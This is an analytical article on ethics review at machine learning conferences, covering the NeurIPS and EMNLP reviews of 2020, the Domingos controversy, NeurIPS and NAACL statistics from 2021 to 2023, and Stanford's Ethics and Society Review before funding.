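# Ethics review at machine learning conferences and the disputes over it

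## The first ethics reviews in 2020 and the charge of censorship

In ethics review at a machine learning conference, reviewers chosen by the organisers examine a submitted paper only for ethical concerns. This is in addition to ordinary peer review, in which other researchers judge whether the work is sound and new. Two large artificial intelligence conferences first used ethics review in 2020: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), the leading meeting in machine learning, and EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), a main venue for research on how computers process human language. Both rejected papers on ethical grounds that year, and by December researchers were arguing in public over whether a scientific conference should do so.

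The stakes are high because machine learning researchers send their important results to a handful of conferences, which publish accepted papers in full, rather than to journals as in most sciences. An acceptance at NeurIPS counts towards a job or promotion much as an article in a leading journal does in other fields. Rivero (2020), in the Quartz article *AI gatekeepers are taking baby steps toward raising ethical standards*, called the conferences the gatekeepers for publishing research. NeurIPS accepted 1,899 of 9,467 submissions in 2020, about one in five, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview*.

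A small hierarchy of researchers makes those decisions. Under NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), a technical reviewer assessed four to six submissions without knowing who had written them. An area chair oversaw the reviews of about 20 submissions and led the discussion of each, and a senior area chair supervised around seven area chairs. The program chairs, who organise the scientific side of the conference, decided the final list of accepted papers. Authors had a week to answer their reviewers before the discussion began. Traditionally, none of these people was responsible for considering how a paper might affect anyone outside the laboratory.

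Universities have ethics committees, but these institutional review boards (IRBs) exist to protect the people whom researchers study. Before a project starts, the researchers describe it, assess the risks to participants and propose ways to reduce them, and the board decides whether the project may go ahead. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that IRBs focus on direct effects on human subjects and pay much less attention to what others later do with the results. Under US federal rules on human-subjects research, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Much of machine learning falls outside IRB review altogether, because a team that trains a model on a public dataset may have no human subjects in the legal sense.

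### Papers that drew protest

*Face Reconstruction from Voice using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wen et al., 2019), presented at NeurIPS 2019, described a neural network that generates a person's face from a recording of their voice. The network learned by matching the identity of each generated face to that of the speaker, and its faces shared several biometric characteristics with the real ones. The public NeurIPS note on the decision does not mention ethics. The reviewers were unconvinced at first and asked for more information, but the authors' reply satisfied them, and one reviewer moved from weak rejection to acceptance.

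A similar system, Speech2Face, appeared the same year at CVPR, the main conference on computer vision. It met a "maelstrom of protests", according to 3M Health Information Systems' column *AI Talk*, which was summarising an article in The New Yorker. The dispute was over whether such work should exist at all. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020), Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York, gave another example, an algorithm that generates comments and could spread misinformation on social media. The feared harm in such cases comes mostly from later use, which an IRB does not consider. Nature's *The battle for ethical AI at the world's biggest machine-learning conference* described the resulting gap in January 2020. Bias and the prospect of harm were troubling the field, and it was unclear whose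 job it was to look out for them.

In March 2020, EMNLP's parent body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, according to the ethics chairs of NAACL (2021), a sister conference. EMNLP (2020) asked all authors to read the code and to discuss in the paper any ethical issues it might raise. The organisers reserved the right to reject papers whose authors had acted against the code or had "inadequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns with their work", so a paper could be rejected even without misconduct.

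ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a public table to which ethics chairs add their own figures, records that ethics reviewers examined 15 flagged papers at EMNLP 2020. The conference accepted eight on the condition that their authors make specified changes, and rejected six on ethical grounds. The organisers had brought in the ethics chairs only after the ordinary reviewing was over. EMNLP rejected more papers on ethical grounds than NeurIPS did that year, although EMNLP is the smaller conference and NeurIPS drew the public criticism.

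### The NeurIPS trial, step by step

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a broader impact statement, a section on the ethical aspects of their work and its possible good and bad consequences for society (*Call For Papers*, 2020). The section did not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the discussion did not apply, according to the conference's FAQ (NeurIPS, 2020). The program chairs later reported that about 9% of submissions lacked the section and that they had rejected none for this reason, though they required it in the final version of accepted papers. Most statements were about 100 words long. These figures come from a post by the chairs that Jessica Hullman (2020) quotes at length in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*.

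Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), technical reviewers then had to judge whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work and, separately, whether the submission raised potential ethical concerns. Answering yes to the second question raised the ethics flag. The organisers' examples were methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, or whose primary purpose is harm or injury. They also told reviewers not to let the flag affect the score, so a reviewer could rate a paper highly and still flag it.

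A flagged paper went to ethics review only if the area chair shared the concern and the technical reviews were strong. The second condition saved labour, because a paper already likely to be rejected did not need another argument against it. It also limits what outsiders can learn from the trial. The chairs' account omits the total number of flagged papers, so they cannot tell whether the technically weaker ones raised worse problems.

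For the papers that remained, the chairs had appointed an ethics adviser and invited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness, whose names they published. It is slightly unclear how much power the adviser and reviewers held. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, had told VentureBeat early in the year that a flagged paper could be accepted only with a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers, which amounts to a veto. The program chairs later described a more collective process, in which the original technical reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs all took part in the assessment before a paper was rejected.

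Thirteen papers went through this process. NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally. The other two presumably passed without conditions or failed for other reasons. Some of the seven had to thoroughly revise their broader impact statements to discuss risks, and ways to reduce them, more clearly. Others had to change the research itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset. The area chair then had to check the final version.

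On Paper Copilot's count, the 13 papers that reached the ethics reviewers were about 0.14% of all submissions, and the four rejections were about one in 2,400. (Prunkl and colleagues give a higher total, over 11,000, which would make both shares smaller.) The 1,899 accepted papers are perhaps a fairer comparison, since all 13 had strong technical reviews and most would probably have been accepted otherwise. By that measure, there was still only one rejection on ethical grounds for about every 475 acceptances. But at least 11 of the 13 papers were either rejected or given changes to make.

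### Could ethics alone sink a paper?

In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS warned that a submission might be rejected for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". The program chairs later reported that four papers with strong technical reviews had been rejected for that reason. On this evidence, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) are mistaken when they write, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, when it also replaced the compulsory impact statement with a paper checklist.

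The confusion probably comes from a narrower promise. NeurIPS assured authors that it would not reject a submission solely because of its broader impact section. Prunkl and colleagues report this rule and, in the next paragraph, the four rejections. The two are consistent because NeurIPS could still reject a paper over the methods, data or purpose of the work.

Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, noticed that a candid statement could still lead to a paper's rejection in practice. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with a paper until the statement reveals a danger, and then flag it, and the ethics reviewers might advise against accepting it. The statement would not formally be the reason for the rejection, but the paper would not have been rejected without it. An author who knows of a risk that reviewers are unlikely to spot therefore has a slightly better chance of acceptance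 if the statement leaves it out. There is no sign that this incentive decided any case in 2020, but it conflicts with the requirement's purpose of encouraging candour.

Prunkl and colleagues, mostly based at the University of Oxford, tried to weigh such costs against the possible gains. Researchers know their own methods best, so they may foresee uses and failures before regulators catch up, and others can then act on the warning, for instance by working on a technical fix. Regular reflection may in time change which projects people choose. A large body of statements would also show where the field agrees or disagrees about a risk.

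Their list of risks is longer. Statements may be vague, biased or speculative, because even specialists find it hard to foresee the uses of a general-purpose technique. Readers may assume that a risk the authors left out does not exist. Companies have reasons to prefer that their employees admit only to small dangers. A short compulsory paragraph may also make the questions seem minor. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto had made this complaint to VentureBeat as soon as NeurIPS announced the rule.

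Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder required nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects, including effects on society. Very few wrote about environmental impacts and none about future effects on society; most kept to minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, the applicants said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who engaged more with the larger questions had brought specialists from other disciplines into the project. If machine learning researchers are similar, this counts against relying on authors alone and somewhat in favour of the other half of the NeurIPS trial, which used separate reviewers with training in ethics or policy.

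### The dispute of December 2020

The best-known critic was Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington. He objected on Twitter around the time of the conference, according to the technology news site GeekWire, and then in an essay for The Spectator, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020). The exchange soon filled with personal insults and got mixed up with the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's disputed exit from Google, but neither bears on the arguments.

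Domingos's main worry was that ethics reviewers would let their politics bias their reviews, and he saw no safeguard against this. In the essay, he linked this worry to the phrase "unfair bias" in the call for papers, though he left out the call's other example, work whose primary purpose is harm or injury. He accepted that data can be biased, but argued that a learning algorithm is a mathematical formula that contains no concept of race or gender and can no more be racist than *y = ax + b*. In his view, "debiasing" an algorithm means adding a bias in favour of chosen groups. If he is right, a conference that rejects papers for unfair bias is enforcing a political programme.

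Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, responded to the mathematical part of the argument in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*. Gelman replied that if the input *x* is biased, then *ax + b* will be biased too, and that people chose both the inputs and the structure of the algorithms now in use. But Gelman partly agreed, conceding that bias is relative to a model and a setting, and that trying to remove it can make things worse. So if experts disagree about what counts as unfair bias, a reviewer who rejects a paper on that ground is taking a side in their disagreement.

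Rumman Chowdhury, formerly the global lead for responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, defended the reviewers' work, writing that qualitative methods have rigour and that ethical assessment can be generalisable. This is a fair answer to the view that ethical judgement is only taste, but it does not explain how the 22 ethics reviewers reached their judgements in 2020, or whether another 22 would have agreed with them. The experience of IRBs is discouraging, since Prunkl and colleagues cite many studies that found high variance in the boards' decisions, although the boards work to a far better defined standard. Such variance does not prove ideological bias, but it leaves room for it. In his essay, Domingos named no paper that reviewers had rejected for political reasons. His objection therefore raises a reasonable question about safeguards, but he gave no evidence that the reviewers of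 2020 abused their position.

He also held that a scientific conference should not be "policing the perceived ethics of technical papers". The leadership of the Allen School, his former department, replied that potential for harm does not necessarily negate the value of a line of research, but that no researcher should be excused from considering it and the field should support trying different ways to do so. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, called considering potential harm "absolutely essential". Raji had argued months earlier that researchers who leave this to ethics specialists misunderstand their responsibility.

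All three replies establish a duty to think about consequences. None of them shows that a conference should refuse to publish technically sound work, the much stronger measure that Domingos was attacking. There is a case for that measure, though the defenders did not spell it out. Conferences control what counts as a contribution in this field, IRBs do not look at effects on society, and acceptance brings a paper prestige and readers. The critics' charge of "censorship" is too strong for what NeurIPS did. Authors could post their papers online before and during review, so a rejection could not keep the work from the public. It could still deny them a credential on which careers depend, and that is serious enough to call for good reasons in each case.

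NeurIPS was an outlier in requiring a broader impact statement, the requirement Domingos named, but not in reviewing the ethics of papers. No other large machine learning conference demanded a statement from every author in 2020, although Hullman had heard that ICML, another leading conference, would follow. The burden on theorists was lighter than the essay suggests, since a single sentence could satisfy the rule. Ethical scrutiny of papers was already familiar in computer science. The review form in ACL's *Instructions for Reviewers* (2020) had a place for ethical concerns, and EMNLP was rejecting papers on ethical grounds. Several ACM conferences on networks and computer measurement had for some years reserved the right to judge the ethics of research on users or their data, whatever an IRB had decided.

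Prunkl and colleagues discuss a study of internet censorship submitted in 2015 to SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites were reachable. After long debate, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top noting the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues conclude that peer review works less well where the peers have not yet agreed on the norms. NeurIPS went further than SIGCOMM by also considering possible future uses of research, on which there was even less agreement.

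Etzioni conceded one point, telling GeekWire that it was hard to argue with Domingos's observations about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas. That complaint is about how people in the field handle disagreement, and abolishing ethics review would not change that. It still matters to ethics review, because norms that nobody dares to dispute in public are a poor basis for rejecting papers.

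The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow raised a milder objection in a January 2021 blog post, *The Ethics Board*. In 2014 he had proposed an ethics board for his own field, mainly to deal with plagiarism and disputes over credit. He accepted that there could be legitimate reasons for the four rejections, for example that authors had violated professional ethics or had unknowingly relied on biased data. But he saw a fine line between rejecting papers for such reasons and rejecting them "because you don't like the outcome or the questions they ask", and he could not tell which had happened in these four cases without seeing the process.

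The replies to Domingos do not address this point, and NeurIPS had published little that would settle it. Outsiders had only the general wording of the call, the names of the ethics reviewers and the totals. The conference published reviews only for accepted papers, so the reasons for the four rejections were not made public. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020) found a related uncertainty about the impact statements: almost 90% of surveyed authors thought it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate. Confidentiality explains part of the silence, since a conference can hardly name the people whose paper it rejected. But with only four cases, NeurIPS could have published a sentence on the fault in each without naming anyone. Readers could then have judged whether the reviewers had objected to the research question or to how the research was done.

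## What NeurIPS and NAACL reported from 2021 to 2023

For 2021, NeurIPS extended ethics review to every flagged paper and replaced the compulsory broader impact statement with a checklist of questions on reproducibility, ethics and impact that every author had to answer. The program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it. Most of the checklist's questions were about disclosure, such as whether the authors had described the limitations of their work. Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, and the chairs promised that "no" would sometimes be acceptable and would not be a ground for rejection.

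The checklist still prompted authors to discuss possible harm to society, but they could now do so anywhere in the paper. The discussion also counted towards the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine. The chairs said they would tell reviewers to reward openness about harms instead of punishing it. That could weaken, but not remove, the incentive to stay silent that Hullman had noticed in 2020.

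After the discussion became optional, most authors left it out. Liu and colleagues searched the accepted papers of 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. In a random sample of 231 of these discussions, 26 proposed a way to reduce harm, and only five described one the authors had put into practice. In another 18, the authors stated that theoretical work had no harmful effects on society.

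NeurIPS published its first criteria for ethics review. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that there had been no public guidelines on which practices or outcomes would count as ethically relevant. The new guidelines covered the foreseeable effects of research, such as injury or environmental damage, and how the research was conducted, such as whether the people in a dataset had consented.

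The organisers described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". They now wanted ethics reviewers to see every flagged paper, not only those with strong technical reviews, reasoning that rejected authors could use the advice in their next version. This required far more people, so NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers, up from 22 the year before. An algorithm matched them to papers by expertise, normally two to a paper, and they joined the discussion with the authors and technical reviewers. They could not reject papers themselves, though the program chairs could do so in extreme cases.

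### The results of 2021

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The program chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight met their conditions. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which joined the process late, had ten flagged papers and one rejection partly on ethical grounds. Ethics review covered about twenty times as many papers as in 2020, but rejections on ethical grounds in the main track fell from four to one.

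Many of the problems concerned data. Some authors had used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, such as Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs. Others had gathered information about people without regard for privacy or consent, had apparently mistreated the online workers who labelled their data, or had skipped IRB review for research that clearly involved human subjects. Some had published attacks on systems in public use without properly warning the operators first.

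A second group of concerns was about how the research might later be used. Work on face and voice recognition could be used for surveillance, and systems that generate realistic text, faces or voices could be used for misinformation. Ethics reviewers often asked only that these papers discuss such risks further.

Domingos had feared that "unfair bias" would become a political test. Technical reviewers flagged 34 papers for discrimination, bias or fairness, fewer than for privacy and security (51) or harmful applications (52). Yet 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in bias and fairness, while only 13 could advise on legal compliance, for which technical reviewers had flagged 28 papers.

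Liu and colleagues read all 96 ethics reviews that NeurIPS had made public, covering 50 papers. In 64 of the reviews, the ethics reviewer recommended adding something, usually further discussion or documentation. Only six recommended removing something, such as an experiment that predicted whether a face was attractive or the Tiny Images dataset. Some ethics reviewers argued against rejection. One wrote that the possible misuse of an image generator was not specific to the paper under review, and another that a single set of authors should not have to answer for an established dataset. These reviews are far from the policing that critics had described, but the sample probably makes the process look gentler than it was, because nearly all the public reviews belong to accepted papers and the reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private.

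It is harder to tell whether the advice changed any research. Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they accepted at least some of the suggestions. They replied to only 31% of all the ethics reviews in 2021, including those of rejected papers. Promises to revise were binding only for the eight conditionally accepted papers, since nobody checked the others before publication.

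Later evidence from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) suggests that many such promises lapse. ICLR publishes its reviews of rejected papers, so Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, could examine later public versions of 446 flagged submissions that had been rejected or withdrawn. They found no change related to the concern in 217 and mainly changes in wording in 153. In the other 76, or 17%, the authors had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details or obtaining consent. The team also read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

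The 17% probably understates the effect on papers with real problems. Nishi and colleagues started from technical reviewers' flags, some of which must have been mistaken, and they could not count projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag. But even if a third of the flags were mistaken and none of those papers changed, only about a quarter of the correctly flagged papers would have changed. If NeurIPS authors behave like those at ICLR, that is a poor result for a process meant to educate authors whose papers are rejected.

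### How consistent were the flags?

Ethics reviewers saw a paper only if somebody flagged it, and in 2021 flagging depended heavily on who reviewed the paper. Of the 265 flagged papers, 257 were flagged by only one reviewer. In an experiment NeurIPS ran that year, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

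Bengio and colleagues published these counts without a measure of agreement, so the calculations here are our own. If the committees had flagged papers at random, at the same rates, the expected overlap would have been 882 × (23/882) × (22/882), or about 0.6 of a paper. The actual overlap of three is well above that, so the flags depended on something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other had only about a 13% chance of flagging it too.

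Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. The two committees agreed on 843 of the 882 papers (95.6%), but 840 of those were papers that neither flagged. With flags this rare, chance alone would produce 95.0% agreement, so kappa is about 0.11, which is very low. The estimate is rough, since one more or one fewer paper flagged by both committees would move it to 0.16 or 0.07.

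Ordinary peer review is also noisy. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the full account of the experiment, found that the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of the papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were repeated. Those figures imply a kappa of roughly a third. Kappa tends to be lower for rare events, so the comparison somewhat favors ordinary review, but ethics flags still seem to have been less reliable.

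The ethics reviewers agreed with each other much more. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35%, both saw one in 39%, and they split on the remaining 26%. By our calculation, that is a kappa of about 0.49, usually considered moderate agreement. This suggests that a different group of ethics reviewers would often have reached the same judgements, but splits were common enough that one ethics reviewer's judgement would be a weak basis for rejecting a paper.

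A second question on the ethics reviewers' form produced less usable answers. For 82% of the papers, at least one ethics reviewer indicated that the authors had not acknowledged the issue. But for 35% of the papers, both ethics reviewers had seen no issue, so some must have reported that authors failed to acknowledge a problem they did not think existed.

Some technical reviewers wrongly flagged papers they simply disliked, for instance because the results were badly presented. Others flagged plagiarism, which was outside the scope of ethics review but which the organisers had listed on the form by mistake. Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the program chairs found further cases by searching the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for terms related to surveillance and the generation of faces and voices. Bengio and colleagues recommended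 better training for reviewers and an earlier, systematic search.

### Did a flag hurt a paper's chances?

In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of the 265 flagged papers, or about 42, against 25.6% of all submissions. At the general rate, it would have accepted about 68. The true gap is wider, because the general rate includes papers that the organisers rejected for formatting violations or that authors withdrew before any review.

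These figures do not establish that flagging itself reduced a paper's chance of acceptance. The chairs rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds, so about 25 of the missing acceptances need another explanation. Flagged papers were presumably already weaker, since some reviewers used the flag on papers they disliked or suspected of plagiarism. Authors also withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions, and many withdrawals follow bad technical reviews.

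The figures don't rule out a penalty either. A flag could have swayed an area chair over a borderline paper without anyone recording ethics as the reason. A similar but openly recorded case occurred at ACL-IJCNLP 2021, a large natural language processing conference. According to the notes in ACL's table of ethics figures, an area chair rejected a paper for ethical reasons during ordinary reviewing, and the ethics chairs decided not to interfere. The conference's official count of ethics rejections, which is zero, doesn't include that paper.

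A better test would compare the two committees' decisions on each of the 39 NeurIPS papers that only one of them flagged. It would still be imperfect, because a committee that disliked a paper was probably more likely to flag it.

### The reports for 2022 and 2023

The 2022 chairs made consistency their main objective, but the flags remained a problem. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers. For 115 of these, they selected no category of concern, and the form gave them no space to explain. The ethics chairs checked all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. They also searched by keyword again for papers that reviewers had missed.

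The datasets track had fewer flagged papers, 81, but a higher proportion had confirmed ethical issues. The chairs confirmed issues in 31 papers and classed two as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe. In the four severe cases, they recommended rejection or conditional acceptance, gave written reasons, and left the decision to the track chairs.

Several disputes that year were about rules the field had not settled. Reviewers disagreed over whether researchers may download data from public repositories to train models, and over how a conference should enforce copyright, if at all. They also raised concerns that several papers lacked IRB review. NeurIPS decided not to require it because access to review boards varies greatly between countries, and a strict rule would have excluded researchers without one. Some participants were still asking whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting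 a technically sound paper, two years after NeurIPS first did so.

In April 2023, NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics, which Bengio, Luccioni and Raji presented in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (2023). A separate Code of Conduct continued to cover plagiarism, fraud and other matters of research integrity. Under the Code of Ethics, researchers should ask for consent when they collect data on real people, or explain why they could not, and should not use withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them. Where no IRB or similar body exists, NeurIPS allows an informal equivalent, such as review by peers. On harm to society, NeurIPS mostly asks authors only to consider or communicate a risk, but one provision bars research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.

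NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* reserved rejection for gross violations and described feedback to authors as the main purpose. They also covered the kind of work that had drawn protest in 2019, giving reconstruction of a face from speech as an example of a contribution that cannot be separated from a questionable application. In such cases, reviewers should examine whether the scientific merit outweighs the possible harm. The guidelines do not explain how to weigh the two, and reviewers with different politics would be most likely to disagree about this.

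In 2023, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions (3.77%) for ethics review, compared with 474 (4.37%) in 2022, and 396 people responded to the call for ethics reviewers. The ethics review chairs, writing for NeurIPS (2023), were pleased that fewer papers in the datasets track had been flagged even though submissions had more than doubled. They saw these trends as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously.

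Two flaws in the published figures weaken that comparison. The first is that the two reports disagree about 2022:

| Flagged papers | 2022, as reported in 2022 | 2022, as reported in 2023 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 419 | 362 | 395 |
| Datasets track | 81 | 112 | 107 |
| Total | 500 | 474 | 502 |

Flags in the datasets track fell from 112 to 107 by the later count but rose from 81 to 107 by the earlier one. The rate fell either way because the track had grown so much. Whether main-track flags rose or fell also depends on which count is used. The chairs labelled their statistics preliminary and did not explain the difference between the counts.

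The second flaw is that the chairs used the wrong total to calculate each area's share of main-track flags in 2023. They divided by 362, the total for 2022, instead of 395. They reported 33.7% for discrimination, bias and fairness, but the correct figure is 30.9%. That is still more than double the 13.0% of 2022, but the share did not nearly triple, as they had announced. Much of the rise may also come from a change in the form. Main-track reviewers had to name at least one area in 2023, whereas in 2022 they had named none for 80 papers and chosen "I don't know" for 38.

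A falling flag rate would be weak evidence about researchers' conduct, because two committees agreed so little on what to flag. Outcomes would be more informative, but NeurIPS reported less about them each year. The 2021 retrospective gave the numbers of conditional acceptances and rejections, the 2022 report gave only the four recommendations in the datasets track, and the 2023 report gave no outcomes.

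### NAACL 2021 and the case for leaving it to IRBs

NAACL, the North American conference of the ACL, ran a similar process in 2021, and its organisers disagreed in public about whether to continue it. Reviewers flagged 156 papers across three tracks, including 8% of main-track submissions, almost three times the rate at NeurIPS. The ethics chairs, Emily Bender and Karën Fort, first asked reviewers who had given no reason to supply one or withdraw the flag, which left 113 papers. Each went to two members of an ethics committee drawn from 22 countries. To protect members from repercussions, nobody reviewed a paper from the country where they worked. NeurIPS could have sent many of its 115 unexplained flags in 2022 back to reviewers in the same way.

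According to NAACL, the ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 of the 30 papers that still had a chance of acceptance as they stood, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four. Some of these papers then failed on technical grounds. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that the program chairs accepted seven papers conditionally, then admitted six and rejected one. Most of the conditions concerned IRB approval, the treatment of human subjects, or the terms of service of websites from which authors had taken data.

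The experience convinced the program chairs that a conference was the wrong place for most of this work. Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, described cases in which the ethics committee cited one clause in a website's terms and the authors cited another. In other cases, the committee objected to a study that the authors' own IRB had approved. An IRB can spend months discussing a study with researchers before it begins, while a conference has a few weeks to review it after it is finished. The program chairs wanted IRBs to judge research on people and universities' lawyers to judge terms of service. The conference would only check that authors had gone through the proper channels, and the ACL might set up a standing board for authors without an IRB.

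The ethics chairs replied that an IRB decides whether researchers should carry out a study, while ethics review decides whether a conference should publish it. The program chairs thought these were essentially the same question. They have a good case on consent and the payment of workers, since it is unfair to authors when two bodies apply different standards to one study. They do not have a good case on effects on society, because their own slides included a sample letter of conditional acceptance with questions about who might be harmed if the technology failed and what malicious uses regulators should know about. IRBs are supposed to leave such long-range effects aside under US rules, so educating the boards about AI, as the program chairs proposed, would not be enough to make them consider these questions.

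The two sides were closer on timing, since NAACL's ethics chairs also urged researchers to consider ethics at the start of a project. They pointed out that if a team has violated people's privacy in collecting its data, nothing it writes in the paper afterwards can remedy that.

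## Stanford's review before funding, and the call for coordination, 2020 to 2024

A group of Stanford professors had already tried moving ethics review to the start of a project. By the time a conference receives a paper, its authors have chosen their data, built their model and run their tests, so often only the wording is still easy to change. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the group's alternative, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020. Researchers who win certain grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) must complete the ESR before they receive the money.

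The professors tied ethics review to funding because researchers often seek funding, which gave the professors some leverage. Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, and voluntary help such as checklists reaches only researchers who already care about ethics.

Ethics checks before funding already existed. In the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and outside experts then screened many of the proposals in line for a grant, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Some American and British funders also asked about effects on society, but Prunkl and colleagues point out that these funders' criteria mostly refer to public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. The ESR specifically covers harm to society and leaves the treatment of research participants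 to the IRB.

### How the review works

Applicants submit a statement of about a page with their proposal. In the first part, they describe the main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they give principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

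Later instructions in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* illustrate the format with a sensing technology that employers or authoritarian governments might use for surveillance. The suggested principle is that the people being sensed should have control. Researchers could apply it by running the algorithm on the user's device and keeping all the data there.

HAI first judges the scientific merit of the proposals and forwards only those it would like to fund. Two members of a faculty panel read each one: a specialist in the project's broad field and someone with a complementary background. The first panels included anthropologists, philosophers and physicians as well as computer scientists. Each panellist writes comments and scores their level of concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned). Applicants receive the unsigned comments but not the scores, which the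 panel's chairs use to pick the proposals that most need discussion.

The panel then immediately recommends the less worrying proposals for funding and asks the other applicants to respond. The chairs handle the correspondence from then on, partly to spare panellists from quarrels with colleagues. The exchange can take several rounds, by email or in a meeting, and usually lasts one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

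The ESR ends with a recommendation, which HAI may overrule. If the applicants and the panel cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides. Formally, the panellists have about as much power as the NeurIPS ethics reviewers of 2021, who could advise against a paper but not reject it. But the panellists can delay funding, and they review projects while applicants can still change their plans.

### A tutoring system and a stress sensor

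One of the first large grants was for AI tutoring systems, which six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology planned to test online and in schools. The panel worried that schools might use the research to justify replacing teachers. The applicants had written that their tools would help teachers have more impact, and the panel asked what in the design would make this true. It also asked how the team would recruit students from different backgrounds, so that the system would not help only communities already well placed to benefit.

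The panel also asked what the software would learn to do. A system meant to keep as many students as possible engaged over the long term may most easily score well by concentrating on those who were likely to stay anyway. It would then neglect groups with high dropout rates, who are often poor.

In reply, the team promised to design the system assuming a teacher would be in the room with the student. A team member specialising in inclusive education would lead the work on representation, and the team would test whether the system generalised to diverse groups. On the goal, the researchers replied that one aim of the project was to find a way round this bias, and they promised to consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these answers.

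A conference could hardly have obtained the promise about teachers, because it shaped a system that did not exist yet. The promise about the goal is much vaguer, though it may have been all the team could honestly offer at that stage.

The panel accepted a weaker commitment from a project on sensing stress at work. The applicants recognised that oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance, but said only that they would take privacy and users' control seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they explained how they would protect data, but not what they would do early on about the risks of commercial use. They eventually promised to explain the system's privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. That might influence other developers, but it would not stop an employer from buying a version without those features.

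### What the first year showed

In its first year the ESR covered 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. The panel asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams to respond, and three of those ten went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% agreed that it had influenced the design of their project. The charts imply that 26 people answered, so the 58% is 15 people, five of whom agreed only "somewhat". The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that figure, which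 is too wide to establish that the ESR influenced most projects.

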